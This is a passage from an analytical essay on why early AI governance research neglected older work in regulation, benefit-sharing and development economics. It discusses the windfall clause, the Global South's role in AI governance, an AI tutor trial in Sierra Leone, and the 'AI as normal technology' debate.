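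In such a deal, the poorer country offers its signature and access to its market. Its signature matters most if it could host a dangerous AI project, which few poor countries could. Access to its market may matter more. Robert Trager and others proposed a scheme in 2023 in which countries certified as following safety rules would restrict trade in AI products with countries that weren't. This resembles Love's idea of enforcing obligations at the point of sale and has the same limitation. A developer loses very little when one small country closes its market. A group of countries could have more leverage by acting together, as the Africa Group has tried to do on pathogens.

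The alternative is to argue that poorer countries are owed a share even if they have nothing to trade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the argument that everyone bears some of the risk from AI and so should share the benefits. It then notes that many international agreements are deals, and describes the Nagoya Protocol, crudely, as "payment for genetic resources". The argument from risk is closer to common heritage, as is Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's principle of "universal benefit". But the argument from risk fits the windfall clause badly, because under the clause a developer that endangered everyone but never made a large profit would owe nothing.

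### Applying the four-question test

The seabed brackets are the nearest match to the windfall clause. Both divide the profits of a future industry before anyone knows who will earn them, at rates that rise with success, for the benefit of humanity as a whole. Governments wrote the seabed rates into a treaty, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues wanted private firms to commit themselves by contract while a windfall still looked unlikely. Because the mechanism differs, the windfall clause is not a reinvention, although they called it a "new policy lever". Access and benefit-sharing is a weaker match because it depends on a provider's consent.

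Both treaties were easy to find in 2020. The seabed regime is a standard topic in international law, and a search for "benefit-sharing" would have turned up the Nagoya Protocol. O'Keefe and colleagues cited neither, which is odd in a report with so many legal references, although most of those concern American corporate law.

O'Keefe and colleagues would probably have given different advice if they had used the older work. One of their arguments for the clause is that people negotiate better in calm circumstances, before the money exists. The seabed negotiators settled terms that early, and governments still abandoned the brackets before anyone had mined anything. The influenza case suggests that companies pay more reliably when they get something they need in return. With that evidence, O'Keefe and colleagues might have asked governments to require companies to sign the clause before winning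 public contracts or selling AI in their countries, instead of relying mainly on goodwill.

Some later researchers do draw on the older debates. One example is the 2024 reference to Nagoya. Another is *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), which cites both research on aid donors' motives and *Information Feudalism*. In that book, Peter Drahos and John Braithwaite describe how companies in rich countries got strict intellectual property rules written into world trade law.

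## Development studies and the Global South

A poor country that received its share of an AI windfall, or AI itself, would still have to turn it into something useful. Development economists have spent decades asking why some countries did well out of foreign technology and others didn't, and they agree on only part of the answer.

Many of the people who raise these questions about AI speak of the "Global South", which roughly means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Radiya-Dixit and Christin interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners for *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, and they gave definitions ranging from geographic regions to places with a colonial past.

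### Four findings about catching up

The least disputed finding is that a country's gain from foreign technology depends on its capacity to absorb it, which includes its schools, its engineers and its power supply. Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps put this into a simple model in 1966. Let *T* be the best technology available anywhere and *A* the level a country actually uses. The country closes a fraction *φ* of the gap each year, and *φ* rises with education:

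d*A*/d*t* = *φ*(*T* − *A*)

If the frontier *T* grows at a steady rate *g*, the country eventually grows at the same rate but stays behind, at *A*/*T* = *φ*/(*φ* + *g*). A country that closes 4 per cent of the gap a year while the frontier grows by 2 per cent settles at two-thirds of the frontier. If AI raised frontier growth to 8 per cent, the country would fall to one-third. It would still grow richer faster than before, but to return to two-thirds it would have to absorb technology four times as fast. AI might also speed up absorption, for instance by improving schools.

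Later evidence supports the basic idea. In 1998 Eduardo Borensztein, José De Gregorio and Jong-Wha Lee found that foreign investment did more for growth than domestic investment only in developing countries with enough secondary schooling.

The role of the state is more controversial. Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s and 1960s that countries which industrialise late need institutions that the first industrial countries could do without. British manufacturers could mostly finance themselves, German industry relied on large banks, and in Russia the state raised the capital through taxes. Alice Amsden extended the argument to South Korea in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989). The Korean government gave firms cheap credit but expected them to meet targets, often for exports, and was prepared to punish those that performed badly.

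In 1993 the World Bank attributed East Asia's growth mostly to stable economic policy, education and exports, and doubted that favouring particular industries had generally worked. More recently, Nathan Lane found that the industries South Korea targeted in the 1970s grew faster than others and kept their advantage after the programme ended. But many other governments subsidised favoured industries with little benefit, so the dispute is now largely about which conditions a government has to attach to subsidies and whether it can enforce them.

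Dependency theory is the most disputed of the four. Its proponents hold that rich countries at the centre of the world economy keep those at the periphery poor. In Arghiri Emmanuel's version, published in 1969, they do this through unequal exchange, because wages differ between countries by more than productivity does. Suppose a Kenyan and an American label images equally well, but the Kenyan earns $2 an hour and the American $20. Kenya then trades ten hours of its work for one hour of American work. Most economists reply that both sides can still gain from the trade, and that Kenyan wages are low because productivity is low in the rest of the Kenyan economy. Cruder versions of the theory had also ruled out growing rich by exporting, as South Korea and Taiwan did.

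Dani Rodrik argued in 2016 that the route those two countries took is closing. In early industrialisers such as Britain and Sweden, manufacturing's share of jobs peaked when income was around $14,000 a person (in 1990 dollars). In India and much of sub-Saharan Africa, it seemed to have peaked at about $700. He called this premature deindustrialisation. Nobuya Haraguchi and colleagues replied in 2017 that manufacturing had not shrunk in the developing world as a whole but had moved to a few populous countries, above all China. Later data showed manufacturing jobs increasing again in parts of Africa, though often in small informal firms. If Rodrik is partly right, poor countries will depend more on exporting services such as call centres and bookkeeping, which language models can increasingly do.

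### What the early agenda asked

Dafoe expected AI to increase inequality, probably between countries as well as within them. He asked whether a country such as Canada could keep the returns on its investment in AI, or whether talent would always drift to Silicon Valley. He also expected governments to support national AI champions, and wondered what they could learn from earlier industrialisation. Gerschenkron and Amsden had written at length about that, but he referred to development theory only in a footnote.

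Dafoe also explained that he did not go much further because he thought research on the world economy mattered most for scenarios in which AI did not yet give a strategic military advantage. Once AI did, security concerns would probably dominate. On that view, a country without a serious AI industry matters mainly while AI remains an ordinary commercial technology.

As with regulation, this was an omission rather than a reinvention, but the older work was easy to find and would have changed his questions. Someone who had read Amsden would have asked what a government should demand from its AI champion in return for support. Someone who knew the idea of absorptive capacity would have asked about teachers and electricity, which also matter for sharing the gains from AI.

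### Absent people, topics and theory

Critics have made three complaints about AI governance, each of which needs its own answer: it lacked people from the Global South, it ignored topics that matter there, and it didn't use theory that would explain the pattern.

The complaint that too few people from the Global South take part in AI governance is the easiest to document. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) cites an estimate that 58 per cent of AI policy and governance frameworks come from Europe and North America and 1.4 per cent from Africa. But she doubts that inviting more people would be enough. She describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution includes people from the Global South while the harms they came to discuss continue, because others still set the agenda and control the money.

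The missing topics are more varied. Arun (2019), in *AI and the Global South*, argues that there are many "Souths", including disenfranchised people inside rich countries. According to Heath's summary of *AI and the Global South* (2020), she uses four cases:

- Facebook's role in the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar, where a product designed in the North did harm abroad.
- Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which local elites promoted and which cut some people off from welfare.
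- The collection of biometric data from refugees in Europe.
- China's sale of surveillance technology to governments such as those of Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

Only the first of these is simply a case of Northern companies harming Southern users. Png's own list is more about the industry's economics. It includes the mining of minerals for hardware, the poorly paid workers who label data, and patents whose licensing fees obstruct technology transfer. She also cites research on the points where internet providers connect to the networks of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple. More than twice as many countries in the South as in the North have no such point, so their providers pay more for access.

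Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, make the complaint about theory. Two of them worked at DeepMind, a leading AI company. *Decolonial AI* draws on dependency theory and a related model of "metropoles", the centres of power, and their peripheries. One of its examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its election tools in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. It intended to use them later in American and British elections.

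They also criticise the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines that came out of a 2017 conference of AI researchers. In their view, the principles concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of general AI, and left out the fact that security risks affect conflict zones in developing countries first. This is a little unfair, because two of the principles are that the benefits and prosperity from AI should be shared widely, though neither specifies who would have to share them.

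The critics who brought development theory into the discussion of AI began with its most disputed branch, which divides the world into metropole and periphery. Mohamed and colleagues admit that this division can oversimplify. The model is useful for explaining who writes the rules, but research on absorptive capacity and late industrialisation would be much more help to a finance minister deciding whether to spend money on data centres or on maths teachers.

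### Whether bystanders can shape the outcome

The early field has a reasonable defence. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models. In 2018, a researcher who wanted to prevent a catastrophe, and who had a few colleagues and little time, could sensibly have started with the governments that might regulate those companies.

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan accept the early field's view that catastrophic risk is the problem, and argue that some Southern countries could affect it. They note that nearly all the existing research was about the United States, China and Europe, and that when Open Philanthropy advertised AI policy jobs in 2023, it preferred people who knew the United States, the EU, Britain or China. The field was not hostile to this criticism. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI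 helped them craft the paper, and Maas commented on a draft.

Three of their four arguments are technical. Southern countries may host the computers that train dangerous models, supply workers whose ratings help train them, or have programmers who can modify powerful, openly released models. India already had 18 national supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there.

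The argument about raters is the weakest, because a developer that dislikes one country's labour rules can hire in another. Data centres give a government more leverage, but mostly after they are built. Raymond Vernon described this pattern in 1971 as the "obsolescing bargain". A mining company can demand generous terms before it invests, but the host government can demand better ones once the mine is built. The effect is probably smaller for data centres, because AI chips lose their value much faster than a mine does and a company can ship them elsewhere.

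Abungu and colleagues also rely heavily on India and Singapore. Singapore is richer per person than Britain, so its influence shows little about what Kenya or Bolivia could do.

Minerals are another possible source of leverage. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, mines most of the world's cobalt, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries rather than the advanced chips that AI developers would struggle to replace.

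The argument from votes is stronger. The 1994 trade agreement known as TRIPS required members of the World Trade Organization to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. During the AIDS epidemic, African governments and their allies asked for a special discussion of the agreement's effect on access to medicines. In November 2001 the members confirmed that a government could let other firms make a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2003 they let countries with too little manufacturing capacity import such drugs. The poorer countries changed how the agreement worked, although they had not stopped it from being adopted.

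Climate negotiations are a less comfortable precedent. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, India argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and that poorer ones needed room to grow. The agreement accordingly says that developed countries should lead with absolute emissions cuts, and only encourages developing countries to move towards them. Abungu and colleagues warn that governments could come to see highly capable AI as essential for development in the same way. A treaty to limit AI might then meet resistance from many countries that its designers had never consulted, so even researchers who cared only about catastrophe had a reason to study this.

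Exposure to harm supports a different conclusion. People in Myanmar had almost no power over Facebook, but the harm they suffered gave them a claim to be heard and information that people at the company's headquarters lacked. The defence of the early field therefore holds for research on how to regulate frontier developers, but not for research on global agreements or on who should benefit from AI, which early researchers also wrote about.

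### Seats at summits and at the United Nations

The best-known measure of participation in AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of a United Nations expert advisory body. The experts looked at seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

The first of those numbers means less than it seems to, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other country could have joined all seven. The second number is more informative, but it leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two UN General Assembly resolutions of 2024, in which countries from every region took part.

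Participation has grown since then. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), India and the African Union helped shape the results of the Paris summit in 2025, but over 100 countries still lack a meaningful voice. India hosted the next summit in February 2026. Before it took place, Sahasranamam (2026) described it in *How the Global South is reimagining the future of AI* as one of the largest AI gatherings the Global South had held.

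Researchers launched a Global South network on trustworthy AI at the summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) summarises the launch, where Urvashi Aneja of the Digital Futures Lab argued that Southern organisations can find risks in real use that laboratory tests miss. This is a better argument for inclusion than fairness alone, because developers need to know about those risks. A model tested mostly in English on American users may well fail differently in a rural Indian clinic.

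TEDIC's *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective* is more critical of the summits. It reports the preliminary conclusion of a series of events with more than 500 participants that Northern companies and governments have captured the summits and that civil society from the South plays a largely symbolic part. This is an example of Png's paradox of participation.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies on AI: a scientific panel of 40 experts, with no more than two from any one country, and a global dialogue open to all governments. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions* (2026) reports that Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group, used the dialogue process in March 2026 to ask for more Southern participation. The two bodies largely address the complaint that people from the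 South are absent from these discussions. But the panel can only assess evidence, and the dialogue is only a forum for discussing it, so neither can impose requirements on AI developers.

### An AI tutor in Sierra Leone

Development economists also offer a method, the randomised trial, which Duflo and colleagues used to study Gujarat's auditors. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes such a trial of an AI maths tutor, involving 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 secondary schools in Sierra Leone's Port Loko District. In each school and grade, about half the classrooms used the tutor in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks, and the rest had ordinary lessons. Students using the tutor worked in pairs on one device, and their teacher planned and led each lesson.

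Scores in the classrooms with the tutor rose 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a median student to the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of ordinary progress in poorer countries. That looks large partly because ordinary progress there is only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The 0.26 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

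Students who were already good at maths gained most. By the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started the same distance below gained only about 0.05. Eighth-graders gained about 0.35, but seventh-graders did slightly worse than they would have without the tutor. A development economist would have expected roughly this, since people usually need some skill already to benefit from a new technology. A government that bought the tutor to help struggling students might widen the gap between them and stronger students.

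The trial also shows how much support the software needs. The teachers had five or six hours of training, and each school had a monitor who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems. Google and Fab AI had worried about low use, because voluntary take-up of new educational tools is often around 5 per cent, but 69 per cent of students reached the 12 hours of use that the two organisations had asked for. A ministry that supplied only the software could not count on the same result. Because the comparison classrooms had ordinary lessons, the trial's results don't separate the effect of the AI from that of tablets, work in pairs or novelty.

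In the report, Google thanks Mohamed, first author of *Decolonial AI*, as one of the project's leaders. The trial was quite unlike Cambridge Analytica's experiments in Kenya and Nigeria. A national ethics committee and the education ministry approved it, parents gave consent, and a charity with decades of experience in the country ran it locally.

Amsden would probably have asked what Sierra Leone learned to do for itself. It did not learn to build an AI tutor, and its schools would lose this one if Google withdrew it or charged more than they could pay. But in group discussions after the trial, 12 teachers said they had learned things from Gemini, including new ways to teach fractions and place value, and they would keep that knowledge without the software.

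## Why early researchers did not use the older work

In most of these cases the older work was in print, and someone at Oxford or Cambridge could have pointed to it. Researchers and critics have suggested that early AI governance researchers didn't use it because they had trained in other subjects, depended on a few funders, often published without outside referees, hired people they knew, and felt short of time. Another suggested reason is that the older fields took little interest in advanced AI. Nobody has measured how much each reason mattered, and most of the evidence concerns technical AI safety or effective altruism as a whole.

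### Training

People tend to cite what they studied. A mathematician who needs a model of a race can build one without ever learning that economists already have several. Some of the works discussed so far fit this pattern:

| Work | Main training of the authors | Older work they used | Older work they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The race model (2013) | Mathematics, philosophy | None from economics | Auction theory, patent races |
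| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Machine learning and nearby sciences | Verification of aircraft software | Perrow, Leveson |
| Dafoe's agenda (2018) | Political science | Perrow, Sagan, Hörner | Nearly all of regulatory studies |
| "Governing Boring Apocalypses" (2018) | Law, including disaster law | Disaster research | |
| *The Windfall Clause* (2020) | American law, political science | American corporate law | The seabed treaty, the Nagoya Protocol |
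| *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) | Law and economics, technology policy | Ayres and Braithwaite, meta-regulation | The Gujarat trial |

Some people in AI safety had noticed the problem. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research group FAR AI, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes their community had made. Eight called it too insular, for reasons that included its quarrel with AI ethics, its distance from universities and its off-putting jargon. Only two said that its computer scientists and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for instance, complained that they treat "human values" as a list everyone can agree on, whereas social scientists think people's behaviour towards one another produces and sustains norms.

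The interviews were loosely structured, so the other 15 may have agreed without mentioning it. The interviewer picked people partly for their range of views and partly because they were easy to reach. Several interviewees criticised Yudkowsky's institute, but nobody from it was available for an interview.

Researchers' training can't fully explain why they didn't use the older work. *Frontier AI Regulation* doesn't cite *Responsive Regulation*, although Hadfield, one of the paper's 24 authors, had cited that book three years earlier. CSER had a leading scholar of risk on its advisory board from the start. The field could also have hired people with other training, but it mostly didn't.

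### One main funder

Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the early field. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, which add up to about $20.4 million:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Work on AI, biosecurity and humanity's long-term prospects | $12.25 million |
| Research Scholars Programme (two grants) | $4.71 million |
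| General support | $2.00 million |
| Doctoral positions | $0.94 million |
| Administration, biosecurity and a survey of economists | $0.55 million |

The largest grant was partly meant to help FHI keep and attract staff for its AI governance programme. Longterm Wiki's *University of Oxford — New Office for Effective Altruism Organizations*, which reproduces the funder's records, also lists $776,271 from Open Philanthropy towards an office that FHI would share with the Centre for Effective Altruism and two related institutes. So the same foundation helped pay for researchers' salaries, training and shared office.

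Critics have mostly worried that researchers would lose funding if they spoke out. In a forum post about their 2021 paper, Cremer and Kemp say they sent drafts to more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they expected to be sceptical. They report that some senior scholars tried to stop publication because they feared that criticising central figures would cost them grants from Open Philanthropy and similar funders. Cremer and Kemp add that they "don't know if these concerns are warranted".

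Several people who made funding decisions replied that the paper would not count against its authors. One wrote that whoever had given the warning did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Cremer's own dealings with the foundation's staff also suggested they would behave well. Cremer thought the harm came from researchers lower down who controlled jobs and acted as though the funder would retaliate. Some of the hostility may also have been about the paper's quality, since one reader found it poorly argued and too broad.

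*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract from a longer text by anonymous critics in 2023, argues that promises mean little when the funders are few and know each other well. It points out that hardly any fundamental criticism of the movement gets funded. But without knowing how many people applied to write such criticism, we can't tell whether funders rejected the applications or seldom received any.

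Even if the fear was justified, it would mainly explain why people didn't criticise Bostrom or Ord. Citing older work on regulation, such as an article on meat inspection, was unlikely to put a grant at risk. A more plausible effect of concentrated funding is that people without the relevant expertise reviewed the applications. A public research council would probably ask a scholar of regulation to review a proposal to study regulation. When Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $450,000, the amount was set by its "Committee for Effective Altruism Support", which also handled grants for FHI's scholars and doctoral students. The committee's members may have been good judges of research on existential risk, but they were less likely than a scholar of regulation to notice that an application had missed thirty years of work on inspectors.

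Some evidence counts against this explanation too. The $450,000 was meant to bring two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher to GovAI as visitors, and one of the FHI grants paid for a survey of economists. Open Philanthropy later gave GovAI another $1.5 million in general support, and in 2023 and 2024 GovAI's researchers published their papers on safety engineering and on principles and rules, which cite a great deal of older work. The main funder was still the same. One change was in the staff, which now included Jonas Schuett, an author of several of those papers who had trained as a lawyer.

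### Forums, reports and referees

The race model, Dafoe's agenda and *The Windfall Clause* first appeared as reports from FHI or GovAI. An institute can publish a report without having outsiders check it for omissions. Many AI safety researchers also skip journals and post their work on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where new members need the trust of existing ones. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, lists the reasons researchers outside universities had given for not publishing at machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, or they were too busy.

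Transformer also reports a complaint much like the one against AI governance. Specialists in language processing say that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, avoid the established conferences and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods.

Outside checks of other kinds also seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main result. With a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and one person did all the coding. The study did not include ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, and they might cite such checks no more often.

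Referees are likely to catch reinvented work only if they know the field it came from. Tai's rediscovery of the trapezoidal rule got past the referees of a medical journal. The race model later appeared in the journal *AI & Society*, and a short version of *The Windfall Clause* passed review at a conference on AI and ethics, but neither venue was an obvious place to find an auction theorist or an expert on the law of the sea. An economics journal would have been a much better test of the race model, because an economist would probably have quickly recognised it as an auction.

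### Hiring and collaboration through shared networks

GovAI was so small in 2018 that one specialist in regulation would have made up a fifth of its staff. Small groups often hire people they already know because it saves time, though acquaintances tend to have read the same books. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant needs vetting, while an acquaintance is "just so much easier".

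Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this happens in a 2024 *First Monday* paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. The paper covers four sites where the AI safety community recruits people and produces knowledge, according to a summary by Princeton CITP, the research centre where they worked together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. In its opening example, a computer science student joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, takes career advice from people in the same circle, gets a job at a technology company and keeps up with research on the forums. A student could follow this path without meeting anyone who had read older work such as Perrow's.

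The study describes one community, without a comparison group or citation counts, so it can't show that AI safety is unusually closed. Economics students, for example, also read what their teachers recommend and then apply for jobs with their teachers' friends. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), a broader paper in the same special issue, quotes the issue's editors as saying that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. If the editors are right, dependence on rich backers is common in computer science and can't by itself explain what was different about AI governance.

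*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) found that about 83 per cent of co-authorships in AI safety and AI ethics stayed within one field or the other. If people had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been roughly 50 per cent, because the two groups are of similar size. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 published at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025.

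Some of the paper's other results are weaker than they look. The connection between the two groups looks fragile because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 53 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors. About half of the authors with at least two papers had also worked on both subjects to some extent.

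The study doesn't measure links to regulatory studies or safety science, and it leaves out the reports in which most early AI governance research appeared. It is still relevant because Raji and Dobbe, who did much to bring system safety and audit research into debates about AI, were closer to the ethics side. So a safety researcher who never worked with that side had one fewer way to hear about the older literature.

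### Short timelines

Someone who expects AI to match human abilities within a few years may not want to spend six months reading about chemical plants. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even a fast conference takes about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". In the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed argues that the AI safety community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency.

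But early researchers neglected the older work most when urgency was weaker. In a survey that Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, AI experts typically gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the 2040s. A decade later, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was 2031, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*. At about the time of that forecast, AI governance researchers began to cite regulatory studies and safety engineering in earnest. If short timelines were the main cause of the neglect, it should have got worse.

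Urgency is also a poor reason to skip the most useful parts of a literature. Reading Coglianese and Lazer's article takes an afternoon, far less time than working out its conclusions independently. A researcher in a hurry would benefit from asking a specialist which five articles to read, but would first need to know one.

### Dismissal on both sides

Academics' scepticism about AI risk made it harder to bring the older work into AI governance. Posner set superintelligent machines aside in 2004 as too distant, and Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics thought research on existential risk from AI was "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young scholar of regulation who moved into AI governance in 2015 might have struggled to get a university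 job afterwards.

However, Krueger and Saphra were mostly describing people in machine learning, and some lawyers were interested quite early. In 2016 Matthew Scherer proposed in a Harvard law journal that an agency should certify the safety of AI systems. Early researchers could also have cited the most useful older results, such as those of Stigler, who died in 1991, even if nobody in the older fields was interested in AI.

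Many people in AI safety were equally dismissive of regulation. Three interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* said that the movement had long underestimated public outreach and policy, and one attributed this partly to a general mistrust of governments among rationalists. Researchers who expect governments to fail have little reason to study how inspectors work, which helps explain why regulation was the largest gap in a field that readily cited Perrow.

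Scholars of regulation and AI governance researchers became more interested in each other's subjects at about the same time. Carpenter, Coglianese and Kaminski all wrote about regulating AI in 2023 and 2024, as GovAI's researchers were taking up older work on regulation. The two groups may have influenced each other, but a simpler explanation is that governments began asking how to regulate AI models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers advising on a licensing law, for example, needed to know about licensing, whereas hardly anyone was asking for such advice in 2015.

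### Oxford and Cambridge compared

Researchers at CSER took up disaster research in 2018, earlier than most of the field. If the explanations above are right, Cambridge should have differed from Oxford in at least some of these respects:

| | FHI, Oxford | CSER, Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | A philosopher | A philosopher, a cosmologist and a software entrepreneur |
| Place in the university | The philosophy faculty, with ties to the Oxford Martin School | A centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities |
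| Funding | About $20.4 million from Open Philanthropy, among other sources | The Templeton World Charity Foundation, Jaan Tallinn and others |

CSER's funding differed from FHI's. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported a CSER project from 2015 to 2018 and then gave it $1,606,435 for another, which the foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes as focused on risk management and policy. That comes to about $0.5 million a year, while FHI's largest grant from Open Philanthropy averaged about $4 million a year over three years. But CSER wasn't fully independent of the circles that funded Oxford. Besides Tallinn's original donation, it had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tallinn is that fund's main donor. People at CSER also quarrelled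 in 2021 over whether Cremer and Kemp's paper would offend funders.

Applicants to any funder have a reason to call their subject new, and CSER did so in a 2015 project that effective altruists didn't fund. *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, the Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of the project, says that such risks "have received little serious scientific attention" and that the need to consider them is new. It says the researchers will improve their approach by learning from their own successes and failures, and doesn't mention anyone else's. Critics later objected to this attitude in existential-risk research.

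Differences in staff seem more important. CSER's 2018 article on classifying catastrophic risks had six authors, including Julius Weitzdörfer, a lawyer who had studied the Fukushima disaster, and the conservation biologist William Sutherland. The other important article of that year, by Liu, Lauta and Maas, came from the law faculty in Copenhagen, and CSER edited the special issue of *Futures* in which both articles appeared. Both articles had a disaster lawyer among their authors, which supports the explanation from training. Cambridge's broader setting may have made it easier to find such people, but the two institutes differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered.

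### A citation study that could separate the causes

A better test would start with specialists in each older literature. Before seeing any AI governance papers, they would list the results that a competent author should use when writing on a given question, such as how to license a dangerous product. Researchers would then check the reports, forum posts and articles published since 2013 for those results, and count credit in the text as well as formal references. They would also record each author's training, funder, co-authors and stated timelines. Each explanation predicts something different:

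| Explanation | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Training | Authors use the fields that they or their co-authors studied, whoever pays |
| Funding | The same author uses less outside work after moving to a grant from the main funder |
| No referees | Journal versions add older sources that the first report lacked |
| Shared networks | Papers with a new outside co-author use more older work, even if that person has the same training |
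| Urgency | Authors with shorter timelines use less older work on the same question |
| Dismissal by older fields | Use of a field rises after its own scholars start writing about AI |

The study would also need a comparison group, such as early papers on governing nanotechnology or geoengineering, to show whether AI governance research neglected older work more than other new fields did.

The reasons are hard to establish, mainly because early AI governance was a small field and most of its authors shared a funder, an office and a way of publishing. Comparing averages across papers would therefore reveal little. The best evidence would come from changes within one author's work or between two versions of one paper, such as the 2013 and 2016 versions of the race model. Most of the authors are still working, so someone could ask them which older works they knew at the time, although people's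 memories of what they read ten years ago are not very reliable.

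## Whether the novelty of advanced AI justified starting from first principles

Early researchers may have been right to neglect the older work, whatever their reasons. Advanced AI might differ so much from reactors, drugs and slaughterhouses that what scholars learned about those does not apply to it. It would then be sensible to work from first principles, deriving answers from basic assumptions instead of existing findings.

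### The case for thinking afresh

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume for the sake of argument that machines far more capable than people will arrive this century, and ask what policymakers would then need. Their list includes "first-principles thinking, wisdom, technical understanding". They argue that first-principles thinking would help because circumstances would change so much that the assumptions built into institutions, habits and norms might stop being true. Policymakers would need wisdom because they might face deep philosophical or religious questions, which call for good judgement and a willingness to abandon a mistaken plan. They should also understand roughly how the technology works, since so much would depend on this one invention.

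One of their examples is a country that gives the vote to digital minds, which can copy themselves. Copies of one mind could soon outnumber everyone else. The country would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let people buy political power by paying for copies. And if an AI system could persuade almost anyone to accept almost any deal, consent would no longer show that a deal was acceptable.

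Dafoe's agenda adds time pressure. Dafoe imagines a laboratory that expects to develop superhuman abilities in areas such as hacking or persuasion within 6 to 24 months. He also notes that newcomers to a mature field take years to find a way to contribute. Put together, the argument would be:

1. Scholarship on safety and regulation describes hazards that don't plan, accidents that people can learn from, technologies that officials can keep up with, and states that can control the important actors.
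2. Advanced AI breaks all four conditions.
3. A finding is unreliable where the conditions behind it don't hold.
4. Time is short, and mastering an older field takes years.
5. AI governance researchers should therefore work from first principles.

Bostrom and colleagues didn't go this far. They mentioned first principles and, in the same sentence, offered an alternative, "an extremely wide and diverse experience base". In the abstract of a Stanford talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe (2018) wrote that the work "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise". So someone could use this argument to defend the early field, but its leaders didn't announce it as their policy.

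### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, as electricity did. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had hardly affected productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they organised and trained workers.

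Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach to safety. Steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the consequences. Regulation shifted more of the consequences onto the firms, and this kind of competition subsided. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controlling AI with tools from system safety and computer security, such as automatic shutdowns when a system crosses a limit. They say their main assumption is that established patterns apply to AI unless there is specific evidence that they don't.

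*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. A technology could spread slowly at first and still be unlike anything before it. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's risks were abnormal, because even developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge.

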